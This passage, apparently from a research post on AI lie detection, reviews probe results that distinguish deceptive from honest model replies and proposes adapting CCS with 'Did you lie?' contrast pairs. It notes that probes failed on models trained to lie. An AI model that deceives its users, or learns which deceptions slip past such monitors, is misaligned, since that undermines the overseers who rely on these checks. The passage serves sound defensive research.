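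Other results are more encouraging. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions. The probes' accuracy was at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% on models with more than 7 billion, and above 90% on versions of those models trained to reason. Cooney and colleagues likewise found, across 31 models, that prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models. The failures on models trained to lie show that we can't assume this trend holds for every kind of deception.

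None of these comparisons appears to include CCS. Burns and colleagues suggested lie detection as a stress test in 2022 but knew of no suitable set-up at the time. Such set-ups now exist. The closest result comes from Bürger and colleagues, who found that CCS did worse than the supervised probes on role-played replies.

CCS needs contrast pairs, but an ordinary chat reply has no ready-made opposite. Researchers could create pairs by adding the question "Did you lie?" after each reply, answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and then train CCS on them. They would still need a few verified lies to set the probe's sign, and they would have to check that the probe wasn't just tracking what the model would say about itself.
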